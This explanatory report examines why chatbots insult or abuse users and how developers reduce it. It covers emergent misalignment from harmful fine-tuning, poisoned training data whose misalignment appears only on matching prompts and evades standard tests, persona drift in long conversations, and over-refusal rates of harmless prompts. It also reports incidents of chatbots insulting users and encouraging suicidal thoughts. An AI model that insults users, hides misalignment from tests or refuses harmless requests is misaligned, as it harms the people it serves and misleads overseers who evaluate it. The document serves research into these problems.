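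In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that harmful fine-tuning switches on an evil character. They took 822 real chatbot prompts that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each prompt's hidden state lay from the average for the training examples. The closer a prompt was to that average, the more evil the answer tended to be after training. The correlation between distance and how evil the answer was averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When the researchers instead prompted a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference.

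Format mattered as well as content. Rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by about half on average. The direction in the hidden states that controlled one misaligned model sometimes failed to control another. Li and colleagues found such a direction in a model trained on insecure code, but removing it from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model worse.

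The −0.73 somewhat overstates the pattern, since it comes from the layer of each model that gave the best result, though the pattern held in many layers. The two explanations conflict less than the Chicago title suggests. A model could have a feature for villains that responds mainly to prompts resembling the training examples. If hostility spreads mostly to similar prompts, a chatbot can be courteous in nearly every test and still be hostile on one kind of prompt that nobody tested.

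Dubiński and colleagues deliberately produced models whose misalignment appears when a prompt resembles the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but when they changed the message "I feel bored on a road trip" to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

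Later training on good examples can hide the problem in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code made their misaligned GPT-4o behave almost normally. Dubiński and colleagues trained similar models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, and the models passed the standard test. But the models still gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the original coding examples, for instance by asking for the answer as a piece of Python text. Wang and colleagues' test contained no such prompts, so it could have missed any misalignment that remained.

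### Drift in long conversations

A chatbot's behavior can also change during a conversation, although its weights stay the same. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues at Harvard (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as one to reply in French and one to be joyful. After each round, they checked whether the first copy still followed its own instructions. Within eight rounds, Llama 2 70B followed them significantly less well. It also began to follow the other copy's instructions, although it had seen only the messages that copy wrote under them.

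Li and colleagues suspect that the drift comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. The weights add up to 1, so any weight on later text leaves less for the system prompt. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the system prompt's share dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They note that this drop accompanied the drift but hadn't been shown to cause it. The models are old, but *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites newer experiments in which several kinds of model also followed instructions less well as conversations got longer.

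In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the hidden states of three models while the models played 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. The characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the models' normal helpful manner, so the researchers could measure how far a model had moved from that manner at each point in a conversation. For one model, the traits least like its normal manner included "petty", "sarcastic" and "flippant".

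They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their normal manner when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in a model's position, so most of the drift was a response to what the user had just said.

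Lu and colleagues write that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its usual character. They conclude that drifting from that character makes harmful behavior possible but not certain. In tests, one model moved about equally far from its normal manner when playing an angel and when playing a demon, but it complied with harmful requests more often as a demon. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

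*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes the blogger nostalgebraist's argument that "the assistant" is an underspecified fictional character. On this view, a model fills the gaps with whatever patterns it has learned about how assistants behave.

### How one insult makes another more likely

Hostile text in a conversation can directly raise the chance of an insult in the model's reply, because the old probability in the preference-training formula depends on everything written so far. In ordinary text, insults come in clusters. Suppose that 1% of the conversations a model learned from are hostile, and that 30% of the replies in those contain an insult, compared with 0.03% in all others. Without any context, the chance of an insult in the next reply is about 0.33%. After one insult, the chance that the conversation is hostile is 91%, and the chance of an insult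 in the next reply rises to about 27%.

Preference training lowers both the chance of a first insult and the chance of another after it, but preserves much of the difference between them. With a score gap of 10 points and $\beta=1$, the chance of a first insult falls to about 0.15 in a million and the chance of another to about 17 in a million, still more than a hundred times as high. If the reward model also scored this conversation wrongly, so that the gap was only 2 points, the chance of another insult would be about 5%.

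These numbers are invented to show how one person could receive two insults in two hours from a chatbot that almost never insults anyone. The first insult can come from the user, from a document the user pasted in, or from the chatbot itself. The Harvard experiment supports the general idea, since the chatbot picked up the other speaker's manner from that speaker's messages alone. However, the experiment tested things like joyfulness and language, not hostility.

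### Which explanations fit the known cases?

Grok's outburst in July 2025 has the best-supported explanation, since xAI ran experiments and traced it to a change in the model's instructions. A model trained to follow instructions will tend to follow bad ones too, as InstructGPT did when prompted to write toxic text.

Bing's behavior fits both drift and imitation, and Microsoft mentioned both long sessions and copying the user's tone. Kevin Roose's questions about the chatbot's hidden side closely resemble the messages that caused the most drift in Lu and colleagues' simulations. The quarrel about the film *Avatar* was too short for drift to be a good explanation. Imitation is more plausible there, because in ordinary text people who contradict each other often become rude.

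The Gemini case is harder to explain because the student hadn't been hostile and was asking homework questions, the kind of limited task that kept models close to their normal manner. A reward model might misjudge a context like this one, a long series of pasted questions, some of them about abuse. The internal GPT-4o model shows that training can lead a model to suggest suicide unprompted, but it is not evidence that Google's training had this effect.

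Drift is also a weak explanation for Yuanbao, which insulted one user during work on code and another after several requests to change an image. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, technical questions and requests for edits kept models stable. Misjudged context is a better explanation, and imitation could explain why a second outburst followed the first. Something in Tencent's training data could also have made the model hostile only in coding conversations, which would fit the January case. "Can't you debug it yourself?" sounds like an impatient reply on a programming forum, and a model could have learned the tone from one. The obscene image remains unexplained, since none of these experiments involved image generation.

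Tencent hasn't published enough detail to confirm any of these explanations, and its phrase "low-probability anomaly" would fit nearly all of them. The company could narrow them down by restoring the conversation to the point just before the first insult and generating the next reply 10,000 times with the same model and settings. If the insult had a 5% chance in that context, about 500 of the replies would be abusive, and Tencent could repeat the test with earlier messages deleted one at a time to find which ones made abuse more likely. If none of the replies were abusive, the insult was probably a very rare output even in that context.

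## What reduces abusive output, and at what cost?

To make a chatbot insult fewer people, a developer can change the text the model learns from, the training that follows, or the software that runs the finished chatbot. Because insults are rare in ordinary use, researchers usually measure how often a model continues a passage in a toxic way or complies with a harmful request. A method that reduces either rate may do little to stop a chatbot from abusing its users.

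### Removing toxic text before training

Training a model on text without insults should make it less likely to produce them. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tested this in *IF-GUIDE* by training small models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text. For one version, they used a toxicity detector to flag training examples and replaced all the flagged ones with clean text. They gave each model the openings of passages, half of them toxic, and had it continue each one 25 times. The table covers Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights. It shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic and, in the last column, how often the model correctly predicted the final word of a story passage, as a check on its general ability.

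| Treatment | All openings | Harmless openings | Final word correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 33.5% | 50.9% |
| Toxic text removed | 35.7% | 20.1% | 49.1% |
| Direct preference optimization | 43.3% | 17.4% | 54.4% |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 2.9% | 46.4% |
| IF-Guide and preference optimization | 4.8% | 2.0% | 45.8% |

Filtering reduced abusive output, but the same detector selected the text to remove and scored the results, which favors filtering. Preference training did slightly better on harmless openings, the closest of these tests to ordinary use.

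IF-Guide, the researchers' own method, leaves toxic text in the training data. It estimates how much each training token contributes to toxic output, selects up to 2% of all tokens, and penalizes the model for predicting them. This reduced toxic output far more than filtering did, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Applying the method as extra training to finished models reduced accuracy by at most 1.4%.

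Filtering training data has drawbacks too. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that models trained on heavily filtered text generated the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognizing it. The strictest filter removed 39% of the data and lowered question-answering performance by 2.7% on average. Part of the problem is that toxic text can also be high quality. Books scored high on quality but also on toxicity, probably because novels contain strong language and sex.

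The lower performance could come from having less training text rather than from losing toxic text in particular. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested this in very small models. Removing all toxic sentences, about 3% of the total, significantly reduced social bias and slightly harmed performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences reduced bias less but harmed performance equally, so the harm came from having less text.

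### The case for keeping some toxic text

A more toxic base model could still become a less toxic chatbot after post-training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using Olmo-1B, another small model. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and varied the share of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language, from 0% to 25% of the data. They trained two models on each mixture, then tried several ways of making them less toxic, including steering the hidden states, as with Anthropic's persona vectors. The table shows average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

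| Later treatment | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Direct preference optimization | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |

Training on 4chan text made the untreated model much more toxic, but preference training then reduced its toxicity to less than half that of the model trained on clean text. With supervised fine-tuning, the difference was small. The benefit was generally greatest when 4chan text made up around 10–15% of the training data, and it shrank at higher shares.

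Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so later training can suppress it without changing much else. In support, they found that probes could identify toxic text from a model's hidden states slightly more accurately when its training data included 4chan posts.

The result is less decisive than it looks in the table. Preference training barely helped the clean model, perhaps because the preference data was general. Coalson and colleagues used preferences chosen to discourage toxicity and got a larger improvement without adding any toxic text. A developer with good preference data might therefore gain less from adding 4chan text.

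The two experiments also conflict less than their titles suggest, because both found that a model can learn from toxic examples what to avoid. IF-Guide shows the model toxic text and penalizes it for predicting that text, so its success doesn't show that models should never see toxic text.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, reached a similar conclusion about harmful requests. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights, gave them safety training, and then fine-tuned them on mathematics problems, which tends to make models refuse less often. A model trained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and one trained on only the safest text complied with 43.8%. Adding harmful text that another model had rewritten with explanations of the risks lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons lowered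 it to 20.0%.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the same group, varied when the rewritten text and refusals first appeared in training. With ordinary sampling, base models trained only on safe text were again the least safe. The safest base models saw only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training and both the rewritten text and refusals after that. Refusals of harmless requests changed little.

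Text added near the end of pretraining can also help. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that adding safety text to the last 500 million tokens reduced the later erosion of refusals from 51.2% to 35.7% on one test and from 11.8% to 7.2% on another. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems improved behavior more than only removing discussion of badly behaved ones did.

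Filtering works better for removing knowledge than for preventing toxicity. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used it to remove medical knowledge and found that it worked better in larger models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering can durably remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons but doesn't seem to prevent toxicity. Its explanation is that toxic behavior doesn't require precise knowledge. This is plausible, since a model has to have read about a laboratory procedure to describe it, whereas it can build an insult from ordinary words such as "waste" and "time".

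### Safety examples and written principles

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on examples of good replies to difficult requests. If too many of these examples are refusals, the model learns to refuse too readily. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a model for businesses, therefore recommends balancing the refusals with examples of replies that fulfil similar but acceptable requests.

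People can't write or grade enough examples to cover every situation, so developers also have models grade replies against written principles. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) used this feedback to reduce the need for human labels. OpenAI's rule-based rewards method breaks a policy into separate rules and scores a reply on each.

A later OpenAI method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about the policy itself. The developer puts the policy in the prompt, records the model's reasoning and answers, and discards the unsafe ones. The developer then trains the model on the remaining reasoning and answers with the policy removed from the prompt, so the model has to learn what the policy requires.

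Until 2025, OpenAI mostly trained its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it. Whether a model complied depended too much on how the request was worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material, but refused when the same question sounded more suspicious.

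For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced this approach with safe completions, which judge the reply instead of the user's apparent intent. One grader gives the reply a safety score $s$ and another a helpfulness score $h$, each between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$r = h \cdot s .$$

Suppose a dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that explains the problem and offers a safe alternative might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore gets a higher reward by helping as far as the policy allows.

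Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, then had people compare their replies to requests related to illegal activity. The researchers also compared GPT-5 with o3, though those models differ in many other ways.

| Model | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Test model trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
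| Test model trained with safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (trained to refuse) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

In the controlled test, helpfulness improved clearly, while the difference in safety was small. The unsafe replies were also less serious, with a third fewer rated clearly unsafe. OpenAI's automatic grading also showed a large gain in helpfulness on malicious requests, partly because it gave a bare refusal the lowest mark. The human ratings are better evidence because the reviewers used their own judgment and did not see OpenAI's policy.

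Judging the reply should also work better against abusive output than judging the request. A student's request for homework help gives no reason to refuse, but a grader that reads the reply can penalize an insult in it. OpenAI did not test this. Its test prompts concerned subjects such as crime, hate speech and private data, so the results don't show whether GPT-5 is less likely to insult people who ask harmless questions.

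Developers extended these methods in 2026. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps a model's refusals but steers it toward explaining them and suggesting alternatives. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developer trained a second model specifically on safety principles, then combined what it had learned with the abilities of a more general model. This lets a developer improve safety and general abilities separately, but the report's account of the method doesn't establish that it reduces abusive output.

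### Checking replies before users see them

Since training can't rule out an abusive reply, a company can run a second program, a classifier, that checks what the chatbot writes. Chatbots usually display text as they generate it. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) notes that the company can either hold back the reply until the check is complete, which makes users wait, or show text that the classifier may later reject.

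Some classifiers check a reply in small pieces. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labels each token safe, unsafe or possibly controversial as the chatbot produces it, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). *SentGuard* (2026) presents a classifier that releases a reply sentence by sentence. It caught 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. *FreoStream* (2026) notes that these classifiers often block sensitive but harmless text because they judge it without the text that follows. For instance, a reply that opens with a threat may go on to explain why the threat is illegal.

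Even a much more accurate classifier would raise mostly false alarms, because abuse is so rare. Suppose one reply in a million is abusive, and a filter catches 99% of abusive replies and wrongly blocks 0.1% of normal ones. Out of 100 million replies, 100 are abusive. The filter blocks 99 of these, along with about 100,000 normal replies, or roughly 1,000 for each abusive one. The chance that a blocked reply is abusive is

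$$\frac{0.99\times 10^{-6}}{0.99\times 10^{-6}+0.001\times(1-10^{-6})}\approx 0.1\%.$$

Blocking is worthwhile in this case only if an insult does about 1,000 times as much harm as losing a normal reply. That is plausible for Gemini's message asking a student to die, but less so for "get lost".

A second check can reduce the number of normal replies blocked. *PGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that reads the chatbot's hidden states, as a probe does, so it can check all traffic with little extra compute. It can then send only flagged text to a slower model. Suppose the slower model confirms 99% of the abusive replies it receives and clears 99% of the normal ones. It reads only about 100,000 of the 100 million replies, and the system blocks 98 abusive replies and about 1,000 normal ones. The number of normal replies blocked for each abusive one falls from 1,000 to about 10.

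That calculation assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. If both flag the same words, the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms.

The company could also generate a new reply when the filter blocks one, instead of showing an error message. A false alarm would then usually cause only a short delay. This works well when the model produced an insult by chance, but the company has to check the reply before showing any of it. It also doesn't help people whose requests keep setting off the filter, such as a translator working on a novel full of threats.

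### When harmless language looks abusive

Models trained to avoid harm sometimes refuse or evade harmless requests, a mistake called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question that contains the alarming word "kill" but is about stopping a computer program.

XSTest, an early test of over-refusal, has 250 harmless prompts that researchers wrote by hand. It showed that models often refused because of particular words, as *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) recounts. A later test, OR-Bench, has 80,000 prompts that sound toxic but aren't.

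Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran these and other tests on six commercial models in August 2026. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each model refused on XSTest, on the hard part of OR-Bench, and on FalseReject, a newer test. Anthropic's separate classifier stopped some requests to Claude Opus 5 before or during the reply, so the table lists those requests in their own row.

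| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, refused by the model | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, stopped by the classifier | 1.2% | 17.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

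XSTest is now too easy to show differences between these models, but the models still refuse many prompts on the newer tests. These refusal rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the test designers looked for prompts that models tend to refuse. People may also disagree about which prompts are harmless.

Jordan used 7,664 prompts, some of them harmful. In the rows for Opus 5, the classifier stopped 794 of them and the model itself refused 790. Retraining the model would therefore leave the classifier's refusals, about half of the total, in place.

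Explaining the purpose of a request doesn't always prevent a refusal. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* tested small models that an organization can run on its own computers and found that invoking legal authority made them refuse more often. A court using such a model to summarize threatening messages could run into this problem.

Filters also make more mistakes about some groups of people than others. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters for training data and three classifiers for chatbots on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 43.6% of those mentioning cisgender people. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38.1% and 21.5%, respectively.

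Two students then reviewed 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of the ones a training filter flagged and 91.3% of the ones a chatbot classifier flagged. The error rate in normal use is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences that only some of the systems flagged. The reviewers also saw only single sentences, whereas a company's classifier can use the whole conversation.

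The systems that Stranisci and colleagues tested flagged a sentence praising two queer characters in a work of fiction, apparently because of the words it used for them, yet often missed explicit hate speech. The paper also cites earlier research in which detectors misjudged queer speakers' dialect, including slurs that they use for themselves, and did worst on text by the people the detectors were meant to protect. In the new test, the classifiers' decisions tended to match a simple list of sexual words, and two of the three classifiers agreed with each other substantially, so using one to check another might not remove many false alarms.

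An abuse classifier needs the request as well as the reply, because the same threat can be appropriate in a villain's speech but abusive in an answer about homework.

### Limits, staged release and tests of new instructions

A company can limit the length of conversations, as Microsoft did with Bing, to reduce drift and the risk of abuse without judging individual replies. But a strict limit also interrupts people who are editing a document or fixing code, tasks in which models drift little. Ending or restarting a conversation only after a hostile exchange would interrupt far fewer people and remove the text that makes another insult more likely.

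Staged release means giving a new version to a small share of users first. If a chatbot writes 100 million replies a day, a release to 1% of users would produce about a million a day. A fault that makes one reply in 1,000 abusive would cause about 1,000 abusive replies on the first day, and the company would probably notice. A fault that affects one reply in a million would cause about one a day, and the company could easily miss it. Staged release therefore protects well against sudden failures like Grok's in July 2025, but poorly against isolated insults like Yuanbao's.

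The company can also test new instructions before releasing them by running the old and new system prompts on the same conversations and comparing the replies. If the new prompt makes one reply in 1,000 abusive, 10,000 test replies will include ten abusive ones on average, and almost certainly at least one. The conversations need to include hostile ones, like the posts Grok was answering. xAI could have run its experiments on Grok's instructions before the incident instead of after it. Such tests delay each change but cost little compared with training a model.

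### Which results can outsiders check?

The experiments on training data provide the clearest evidence about causes because researchers trained matched models that differed mainly in their data, and others can repeat the work. But the models were tiny by commercial standards, so the same methods may not work on a current chatbot. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri and Duchi, 2026) found that, with enough computing power, models did best with no quality filter, so the effect of discarding text on performance may also change with scale.

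OpenAI's controlled test of safe completions used conditions closer to those of a commercial chatbot, but only OpenAI has the two test models and the user prompts. The evidence for conversation limits and corrected instructions is weaker still, because it is mainly Microsoft's and xAI's own accounts of what they did after an incident. SentGuard's accuracy figures also come from its developers. Qwen3Guard has had more outside scrutiny because Alibaba released the model, so Stranisci and colleagues could run it themselves.

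Over-refusal is easier for outsiders to measure than abuse because it is much more common on suitable tests. Jordan found hundreds of refusals by each model with 7,664 prompts, but measuring unprovoked abuse would take far more prompts.
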